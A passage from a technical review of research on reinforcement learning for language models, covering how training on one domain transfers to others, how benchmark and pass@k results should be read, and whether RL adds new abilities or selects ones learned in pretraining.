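Training experiments can show whether learning one skill improves another, which correlated test scores can't. Researchers train a model on one kind of task, test it on others, and compare its scores with those from before the training. In the experiments published so far, RL on one kind of task usually helps with similar tasks and helps much less with dissimilar ones. More varied training improves transfer, at least among tasks that a program can check.

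### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared each of 18 open RL-trained models with the model it started from, using 16 tests of mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, a category that covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on tests from the domains the RL had covered, but fell by 3.2 points on the other tests.

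Results varied widely around these averages. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 on both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained on, so poor training may explain some of the losses elsewhere. The median model gained 1.7 points inside its training domains and lost 2.5 outside them.

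The developers had also used different methods and mixtures of tasks. To remove those differences, Hu and colleagues ran RL themselves on three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, training each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else combined. It improved at code, so the losses came from the knowledge tests. The copy trained on code also got worse on those tests.

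Their explanation is that mathematics and code follow definite steps under fixed rules, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting statements in a long document. The third copy complicates this explanation, because practice on knowledge questions improved its mathematics but lowered its scores on knowledge tests. Knowledge may be too loose a category to count as one domain. One of the 18 open models, trained on finance, fell from 64% to 48% at checking statements against tables.

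The results also depended on the starting model. The same mathematics training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Both models improved by about 5 points more in mathematics than elsewhere, but the Llama model's other scores rose slightly instead of falling.

These results are much stronger evidence that RL mainly improves the tasks it trains than that it undoes pretraining. Among the open models trained on mathematics, code or both, scores rose by an average of 11 points on mathematics and 6 on code. These gains did not carry over to the knowledge tests, where scores fell by an average of only 0.27 points.

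### Better than imitation, but still limited

An earlier paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), drew a more optimistic conclusion. It reports training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks: a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, and following directions through city streets. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the street task, training used compass directions, and the test required "left" and "right" instead. RL raised per-step accuracy on the test from 81% to 92%, while SFT lowered it to 1%.

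Supervised fine-tuning clearly did far more damage here than reinforcement learning, but the test tasks were the training tasks with one rule changed. Success on them doesn't show whether training a model on a card game would improve it at anything other than cards.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics failed to transfer the gains to other domains. Models trained with RL consistently transferred their gains better than models trained with SFT. The researchers then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, and another learned by RL from whether its own answers were right.

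| Average score | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The second row covers science, code, planning and medical questions, and the third covers conversation, following instructions, common sense about time and spotting made-up facts. (The paper gives RL's average in the second row as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.) RL on mathematics alone seems to have improved everything.

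Two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 11% to 65%. SFT raised it to 69%. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model that much planning, so the base model was probably failing for a simpler reason, such as not answering in the expected form. RL added only 2.6 points on the medical questions.

The planning test also dominates the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use, the Transferability Index:

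$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score has a large effect on the index. The RL model's index for other reasoning depends heavily on the planning test. The paper reports an index of about 80, which would suggest that four-fifths of the improvement carried over, but without the planning test the index is about 15.

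The results of Hu and Huan are compatible because they use different comparisons. Huan mainly compares RL with SFT, so RL can score higher partly by doing less harm. SFT more than halved the scores on tasks that need little reasoning. Hu compares a model before and after RL, so RL has to improve on the starting model to show a gain. The starting models also differed. Huan's base model had no post-training, so practice at answering questions of any kind could help it on nearly all tasks. Most of Hu's models had already learned to answer questions, which left less for RL to improve outside the subject used for training.

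RL's advantage may come from the data it trains on rather than from the reward. The final version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (ICML 2026) identifies on-policy training as the main cause of transfer. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has produced itself, whether through RL or supervised learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, also looks for the explanation in the training data, and notes that SFT on another model's answers can sometimes match or beat RL.

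RL's advantage also depends on what the model can do beforehand. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave Qwen2.5 models a full description of how ten yes-or-no variables influence one another, and asked for probabilities. There were three types of question, which a garden sprinkler can illustrate:

- Association: the grass is wet, so how likely is it that the sprinkler is on?
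- Intervention: if someone switches the sprinkler on, how likely is the grass to be wet?
- Counterfactual: the grass is wet, but how likely is it that it would have been wet with the sprinkler off?

The researchers trained each model on one type of question and tested it on all three. RL beat SFT on the types a model had not practised when the model had 7 or 32 billion parameters, but not when it had 3 billion. Before training, the smallest model tried to work through the calculation but rarely got it right, and after RL it often just stated an answer. No model learned a proper method for the counterfactual questions, and hints in the prompt made little difference.

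The main comparison favours RL, because the RL models could reason before answering and the SFT models had to answer immediately. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, with no extra training, beat the SFT model of the same size.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Transfer matters even more for agents, because every workplace has its own software and rules. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each Qwen2.5 model in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

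| RL environment | Shopping | Search | Crafting game | Household | Grid world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shopping | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting game | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

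RL raised scores by an average of 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others, where 15 of the 20 scores rose. The pattern was much the same for the 3-billion-parameter model, with gains of 51 and 3.3 points.

The largest gain and the largest loss in an unfamiliar environment were both in shopping, and Xi and colleagues explain each. Training on search raised the shopping score by 18 points because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training in the grid world lowered it by 18 points because that environment lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to depend on the list. RL did harm the model here, but the harm came from a habit that suited one environment, and it doesn't show that the model lost any knowledge of shopping.

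RL transferred far better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training on only the easier shopping tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17% to 78%.

The researchers also trained agents in one environment after another. A model trained on shopping and then on the crafting game scored 82.5 in the game, slightly more than a model trained only on the game, and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. If RL generally overwrote earlier learning, the shopping score should have fallen much more. Some longer sequences caused more forgetting, mainly in the household and search environments, but after all five rounds the scores were comparable to those from training on all the environments together.

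Training on an additional environment didn't always help with unfamiliar ones. When training on the grid world followed training on the crafting game, the shopping score fell from 38 to 23. Order also mattered, with scores 16 points higher in the crafting game and 10 points higher in the household when the grid world came before search rather than after it.

### What benchmark scores can hide

Developers usually test generalization on questions they kept out of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that this check has become too weak for RL. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then scored both on the test questions.

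A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.0% on the MATH benchmark after RL on the training questions, and the same after RL on the test questions themselves. A tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.6%. Training on the test questions did help SFT on plain answers, which scored 64% with them and 24% with the training questions.

Chen and colleagues take the vanishing gap as a sign that the benchmark can't distinguish general skill from a good fit to one style of question. The gap would also vanish if RL had taught a skill that works on every question of that style. Either way, a high score on withheld questions is weak evidence about performance on other kinds of problem.

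They therefore trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of problems that were progressively less similar in meaning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group, 6.5, 5 and 1.25 on the next three, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the final loss amounts to two problems and could be chance. The steady decline across groups is more convincing, and it also appeared in a 3-billion-parameter model.

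Averages can also hide differences. Five models, each trained on one difficulty level of MATH, had overall averages between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the model trained on that level beat the others by 9 points, compared with less than 3 on the easiest. These gaps are somewhat exaggerated, because each model was tested on the same problems it had trained on.

In another test, the model had to apply an altered rule of mathematics, such as a different order of operations. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had been trained with RL, scored 75% on ordinary problems and 41% on the altered ones. The test didn't compare the model before and after RL, so the result doesn't show that RL caused this weakness. Larger pretrained models had a similar weakness when they were told to redefine π in McKenzie and colleagues' contest.

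### Whether transfer grows with variety

Amodei expects RL to generalize better as developers add more kinds of task. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to add variety: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and more environments with different rules. Amodei's prediction is mainly about the third.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares RL on a single domain with RL on five domains at once. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on 14 million examples, then trained separate copies of it with RL. The table shows results from one test per domain.

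| RL domain | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Instructions | Tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 70.4 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 50.3 |
| Coding | 55.2 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 50.6 |
| Science | 56.4 | 53.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| Instructions | 60.5 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 59.5 | 50.6 |
| Tool use | 54.6 | 54.3 | 46.1 | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| All five | 73.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 |

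Training in a single domain raised scores in that domain by 13.5 points on average and scores in other domains by 3.3. Of the 20 scores outside the trained domain, 19 rose, though many by very little. Training on mathematics raised the science score more than training on science did, probably because the science test requires a lot of calculation. These results are more favourable than Hu's, but none of the tests covers law, finance or medicine.

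Training on any other single domain did little for tool use, but training on all five domains together gave slightly better results than training on tool use alone. If the mixed run drew on the five collections in proportion to their size, it also included less than a third as much tool-use training. Practice in other domains may therefore help once a model has some experience with tools, although the model trained only on tool use may have stopped improving before its run ended. We can't tell from the mixed run whether variety helps with an untrained domain, because it included all five.

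Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) come much closer to testing Amodei's prediction in *RLVE*. They built 400 small environments, each a program that generates endless problems of one type and checks the answers. Examples include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding a path that visits every point in a network once. They set aside 50 environments for testing, then trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, using the same training setup. For all four models, training on more environments led to better scores on the 50 test environments.

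Since even one environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than extra data. But all 400 environments contain mathematical or logical puzzles. With 256 of them in training, an unfamiliar puzzle is more likely to resemble one the model has practised, and the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from that resemblance or from a broader skill.

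Zeng and colleagues also tested on benchmarks that the environments did not imitate. They started with a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of RL. Another 1,100 hours on all 400 environments raised its average on six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours instead added 0.5 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the original training already covered five domains and the new environments also adjusted their difficulty as the model improved, which the researchers showed to be useful by itself.

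Other studies find an effect in the same direction, but its cause is less clear. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 artificial problems from four coding environments improved its mathematics more than training it on 25,000 real contest problems did. The two sets of problems differ in source as well as variety, so either could explain the result.

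*Agent-World* (2026) reports that agents' average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18% with no training environments to 39% with 1,978. Part of that gain comes from having any training at all, but scores also rose sharply between 10 and 500 environments, and more slowly after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) found diminishing returns much earlier, between 50 and 85 environments, in models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

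The evidence supports Amodei on puzzles, mathematics, code and tool use. None of these experiments varied the number of training environments and then tested the model on legal analysis, fiction or research judgement, so they don't test his claim about work that no program can check. Hu's results for law and medicine give some reason to doubt that claim.

### How far small experiments apply to leading models

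The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The RL runs are also short. Hu's main runs made one pass through 40,000 problems, and the single-domain runs in *To Mix or To Merge* lasted 400 steps. Leading laboratories train larger models for longer in many more environments, but have published little about transfer.

It is unclear whether transfer would be stronger or weaker at that scale. Hu and colleagues found that gains inside the training domain grew faster with model size than gains outside it. Lu and colleagues found that the disadvantage of training on a different type of question from the one tested generally shrank as models got larger. But Hu's domains differ much more from one another than Lu's question types, which all involve calculating probabilities from the same kind of description.

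Longer training could also widen or narrow the gap between gains inside and outside the trained domain. In Hu's mathematics run, the gap widened with more steps, then levelled off after about one pass through the problems. A lab that keeps adding new environments may avoid this pattern, since its model would not be repeating the same problems. It would also have fewer untrained tasks left for measuring transfer.

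## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among those already there

According to Lambert's Elicitation Theory, post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already had. If so, RL can achieve little that pretraining did not make possible, however varied its tasks are. Many experiments on mathematics and code support this view. In other experiments, models learned to solve problems they almost never solved before RL, usually by combining skills they already had.

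### Measuring success over many attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contains at least one success:

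$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if one of four attempts is correct and $k$ is 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the first formula would give 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, and after RL it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 7.5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, because the base model almost always solved B at least once in 100 attempts.

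| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained one at ten attempts. The RL-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can generate 100 attempts and recognise a correct answer.

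### Base models catch up

Real models often behave like this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

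In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. They gave each model 512 attempts at 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
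| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Here the base models caught up with the RL-trained models only at around 256 attempts, and the final differences are too small to show that RL reduced what the models could solve.

Yue and colleagues have other evidence for selection. On a 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved. The researchers also calculated how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers to two problems. The answers resembled those the base model was already most likely to write, though two problems is a very small sample. In a separate RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

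*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, at least one answer to each problem was correct. On average, 23.5% of its answers were correct, so correct answers were not rare before RL. The study attributes most of the effect of short RL runs to formatting, but reports a modest real gain in reasoning from longer runs.

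Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and the distilled version did better however many attempts the models were allowed. This is probably because R1's solutions can contain methods that the smaller model would never have come up with. But R1 was itself trained with RL, so some of those methods may have come from RL on a much larger model. The comparison shows that a model can learn new methods from a stronger one, but not that imitation is generally better than RL at producing them.

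### Which habits RL amplifies

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data most base models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell which of a model's behaviours came from pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They used mathematical text and code plus up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in one collection, TinyGSM, are short computer programs for word problems, those in the second are code in a different style, and those in the third are written in ordinary language.

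The researchers then used RL on school word problems, rewarding only correct answers. Within its first pass through the problems, a small model trained on all three collections switched to writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs. Its accuracy rose most during this switch, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. A stronger KL penalty kept some of the ordinary-language solutions and prevented this fall, with little loss in pass@1. But in a test by Yue and colleagues, adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

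RL usually converged on the format in which the base model was already most accurate, even if that format was not the most common. In one run, 28% of the model's answers were in TinyGSM style at the start and 62% were in the other code style, but TinyGSM became the dominant style. With twice as much of the other code style in pretraining, RL converged on that style instead, although it was less accurate, and overall accuracy dropped. Larger models mostly answered in ordinary language.

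This is direct evidence that RL selects among behaviors learned in pretraining, and occasionally selects a bad one. But RL may also do more than select. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM had no other format to switch to, yet RL still improved it. Some of that improvement came with more consistent formatting. RL on the word problems also improved results on harder mathematics that the training had not included.

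### Getting similar gains without training

If RL only makes likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same effect from the base model by changing how we sample from it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is greater than 1, answers that were already probable become more so. Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

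Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from the common practice of sampling at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier one at a time. Suppose a model has one solution beginning "Let", with probability 40%, and three beginning "First", with probability 20% each. With a power of 2, the "Let" solution gets a weight of 0.16 and the other three get 0.04 each, so the model chooses "Let" 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling instead squares the total probability of each first word, 40% for "Let" and 60% for "First", so the model chooses "Let" just 31% of the time. Sampling whole answers therefore favours a first step that leads to one very probable solution over one that leads to several less probable ones.

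Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate these weights, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version, mainly according to how probable each version is under the base model, and repeats this ten times before writing more. It uses no information about whether an answer is correct. The process generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

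The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RL used only mathematics problems, so the coding and science tests were outside its training.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling achieved 87% of RL's gain in mathematics and did better than RL at coding. Even sampling at a low temperature achieved about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics, so a large part of RL's apparent benefit came from making the model less random. Power sampling also did better than RL when the model had more than one attempt, because it didn't reduce the variety of answers as much. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, later made the method up to 12.6 times faster, with similar or better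 accuracy.

But Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results with power sampling on other models. On mathematics problems of the same kind, it achieved only 18 to 27% of RL's gain. On the harder AIME problems, it did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. It also had trouble with long answers, and the share of AIME attempts with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a fairly low temperature. If we measure Karan and Du's mathematics gain from their low-temperature result, power sampling achieves 61% of RL's gain instead of 87%, which is still far more than Zhang and colleagues found.

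Zhang and colleagues then looked for what sharpening did not account for. They let the 4-billion-parameter base model write the answers, but inserted the RL-trained model's token whenever the two models had different most probable next tokens. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

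The RL-trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work. When the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. So RL had taught the model something about when to make particular choices that neither sharpening nor simple rules reproduced. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61.5% for either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the base model could never have found those solutions.

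### Building new skills from old ones

The clearest evidence that RL can add abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. One removes repeated letters, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts marks around every character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each function separately. Then they hid the definitions, trained the model with RL on problems that applied two functions in a row, and tested it on combinations of functions it had not practised together.

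Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the RL included neither kind of problem. RL on single functions left accuracy on both near zero. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems did too, never exceeding 2.6% on three-function problems.

On the harder problems, the pass@k results were the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. On five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it had for Yue and colleagues. If a benchmark consists mostly of problems the base model can already solve, its average can hide a new skill that shows up only on the rest. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion."

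RL also changed the mistakes the model made. Before RL, the model ignored the instruction to combine functions in more than half of its wrong answers to three-function problems. Afterwards that mistake disappeared, and most failures came from getting one of the functions wrong. The skill of combining functions also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the model has to reach a target number using given numbers. Models that had learned the basics of the puzzle solved 35% of the three-number problems after RL on combined string functions, compared with about 17% without it. A model that hadn't learned those basics failed completely.

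The experiment shows that RL made the Llama model succeed on problems that it had hardly ever solved even in a thousand attempts. Someone who favours the selection view could object that the model had surely seen nested functions in pretraining, and that RL only taught it to use that knowledge here. This is possible, but nearly every skill is a combination of simpler ones, so it is then hard to say what would count as a new skill.

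Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, got a similar result with a small model whose pretraining they controlled completely. The model had learned to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time. RL first made these steps more reliable, and then the model began to combine several steps into one valid shortcut, which it reused. Supervised training on the model's correct answers improved it at first, but progress then stalled and the model produced many invalid shortcuts. In a test on simplifying logical circuits, Qwen3-4B after RL found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

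*Composition-RL* (2026) also provides some evidence from more ordinary mathematics. It links problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. After RL on linked pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78% instead of 58%. Practice at combining problems therefore helps with longer combinations, though these comparisons don't show that the original models could never solve the chains.

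The gains have limits, however. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' solutions to the Countdown puzzle. RL helped models with more numbers than they had practised on, and with solution structures they had not seen. But models learned solutions that split the work evenly before those that required a long chain of dependent steps, and some structures that split it unevenly remained difficult.

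### Problems that the base model never solved

Researchers can also look for new abilities by training for longer, or by choosing training problems that the model can't yet solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer than usual, expanded what a model could solve on tasks where it had started out doing poorly. The gains were in two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. This fits the idea that RL has little room to add anything on benchmarks where the base model already does well.

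*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a starker result on a family of problems based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building simple machines. Before RL, Qwen3-4B solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. After several stages of RL, it solved them all. The test problems came from the same family as the training problems, so the result doesn't show a broad new ability, but it's hard to explain as RL only making common answers more common.

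Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted the problems that ordinary RL can't learn from because every attempt fails. They gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. A stronger model then wrote solutions to about 20 of these. The researchers trained the original model briefly on the solutions, continued with RL on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times.

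The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Before the curriculum, the models failed on 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately, and afterward they solved 226 of those. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188 because the models also stopped solving 38 that they had solved before.

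RL may not account for the whole gain. The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found could extend the range of problems a model solves. The starting models may also have been able to solve some of the 226 problems already. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has a 43% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the starting models would probably have solved some of the 226 with another 256 attempts.

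The starting scores were also surprisingly low. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 20% of a set of competition problems on its first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model on a test with the same name. If unfinished or badly formatted answers partly caused the low scores, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish and format answers.

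### What pass@k can show

Guessing can inflate pass@k when $k$ is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses would almost always include the right answer. A base model that catches up with the RL-trained model after hundreds of attempts may therefore just be making more varied guesses.

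Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 school word problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the harder competition, this was true of five of the six problems they could judge. Their coding results agree with their mathematics results, and a program that passes a whole set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. So guessing doesn't explain their finding, but it makes small differences at large $k$ hard to interpret.

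A more basic difficulty is that any model would eventually solve every problem if given unlimited attempts, as Yuan and colleagues point out, because every possible answer has some probability of appearing. So we have to choose how many attempts count before we can say that a base model "could already" solve a problem. An ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts is of little practical use unless something can pick out the correct answer. A test suite can do that for code and a proof checker for mathematics, although a thousand attempts take a thousand times the computation of one. For legal advice, a person would have to read all thousand drafts.

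Long tasks blur the distinction further. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. RL has only made a familiar action more likely at each step, but the model can now finish a task it almost never finished before. This matters a lot for models that work as agents, but most pass@k studies use problems with one short answer.

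A lower pass@k after RL doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge. A model that uses the same wrong approach every time will keep failing, even if it still has the knowledge to use a better one. Yue and colleagues sampled from the RL-trained model at a higher temperature to restore variety. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better with many attempts. More random word choices may not be enough to make a model use a different method, so the test doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone.

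### When RL selects and when it adds

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often models already solve their training problems when RL begins. If a model solves them fairly often, RL can raise its score quickly by making those successes more frequent, and finding a new method brings little reward. Most of the models that Yue and colleagues studied were trained with RL on standard mathematics and coding problems, which they could probably already solve fairly often.

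If the model almost never succeeds, RL has nothing to reinforce. Clay and colleagues' experiment with a film quotation gives a rough idea of how often it must succeed. A model that produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned it after about 40 steps without progress, but another that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. The threshold depends on how many attempts the model makes during training, so it would be lower in a larger run.

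*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the same problem with combinations of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After supervised practice at combining functions, accuracy started at about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

This could also explain why *Select and Improve* (2026), which used RL on chains of three to five algebra problems, seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its model improved if earlier supervised training had included some chains of two, but not if the model had only practised the problems separately. Yuan and colleagues started RL with chains of two, which their model could sometimes solve already, so it had successes to learn from. The training also has to reward combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills produced high scores on each, but the models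 usually failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed close to zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

Developers can make rare successes more common by starting with easier problems, adding a few worked solutions, or giving partial credit. When Clay and colleagues rewarded models for getting closer to the film quotation, RL could teach it even to models that had assigned it almost no probability. This required a reward that reliably guided models towards the answer, which is easy to design for a known sentence but much harder for an unsolved research problem.

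We should therefore expect RL to both select among existing abilities and add new ones in the same model. Researchers found this in chess, where RL amplified some familiar moves and also produced new ones. RL seems to add an ability only when the model already has the component skills, the training rewards combining them, and the model succeeds at least occasionally or gets useful partial credit. For most tasks, the component skills and the first successes both come from pretraining.

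## How pretraining sets the returns to reinforcement learning

If a model's first successes usually come from pretraining, the same amount of RL should achieve more on a better pretrained model. Researchers have tested this by pretraining many versions of a small model and running RL on each, which would be too expensive with the largest models. The prediction mostly holds, at least when the pretraining text is relevant to the RL tasks.

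### Thirty-six combinations in chess

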